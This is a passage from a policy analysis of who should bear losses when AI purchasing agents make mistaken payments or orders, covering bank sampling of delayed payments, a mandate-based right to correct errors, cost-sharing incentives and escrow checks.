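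Banks could also release a small random sample of suspicious low-value payments without delay, at their own expense. The number that proved fraudulent would show how accurate the warnings were. If banks published these results, along with how long they delay payments and why they refuse agents, regulators could use the evidence to adjust the £500 threshold. The data would also help show whether a bank was using security as an excuse to exclude a competitor's agent.

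Insurers need much the same data to charge careful providers less. Collecting it has a cost, and data protection law limits what companies can do with it. But Freshfields considers it essential that firms can trace an agent's transaction from beginning to end for compliance, disputes and fraud investigations.

### A right to correct errors in contracts

In contracts, a right to correct errors can serve the same purpose as refunds for payments. If the shop can return the 900 unwanted lamps, it avoids a £3,600 loss. Someone still has to pay £900 to collect them, and the choice of who pays affects who checks the agent.

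If either business pays the whole £900, the other has little reason to check, but paying £450 each gives both some reason. Suppose that one unusually large order in 200 is a mistake, so asking the buyer to confirm such orders avoids an average loss of £4.50 per order. If asking costs the wholesaler £2, half in staff time and half in lost sales, it will ask when it bears half the loss, or £2.25. If the agent provider joins as an equal third party, the wholesaler's share falls to £1.50 and it stops asking. As with payments, the remedy is a rule for everyone. Requiring all wholesalers to confirm unusual orders with a person would protect the careful ones from losing impatient buyers to rivals.

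The shop would cancel the purchase first. Whoever paid for the return could then recover the money from the provider, as in the refund system, if the provider's agent had exceeded a recorded limit.

A right to correct errors invites false claims. If an agent books a £400 flight and the price falls to £300, the traveller could claim the booking was a mistake, cancel it and book again. The right should therefore apply only if the order conflicts with a mandate recorded before the agent placed it. An order for 1,000 lamps conflicts with a mandate for 100. The same order doesn't clearly conflict with an instruction to keep the shelves stocked, so a shop that gives vague instructions would still bear the risk of mistaken orders.

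Some corrections could be automatic. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes that the parties agree before signing who will be responsible for each assumption that might fail. If records can establish that an assumption failed, the contract could trigger a refund from money set aside for the purpose. For example, a computer could compare the payment instructions with the payment service's statements. For the lamps, it could compare the quantity ordered with the mandate before releasing the shop's money from escrow. Correcting an order costs least before the wholesaler has loaded the van, so even a short hold on unusual orders could avoid most of the £900.

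Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable expected contracts to determine much of how losses are divided between businesses. That is realistic for large companies with lawyers. A small shop usually accepts the seller's standard terms, and a seller that profits from mistaken orders would use those terms to waive the shop's right to correct them. Parliament could make the right impossible to waive for the very small businesses that the scam refund rules already protect, and let larger buyers give it up for a lower price.
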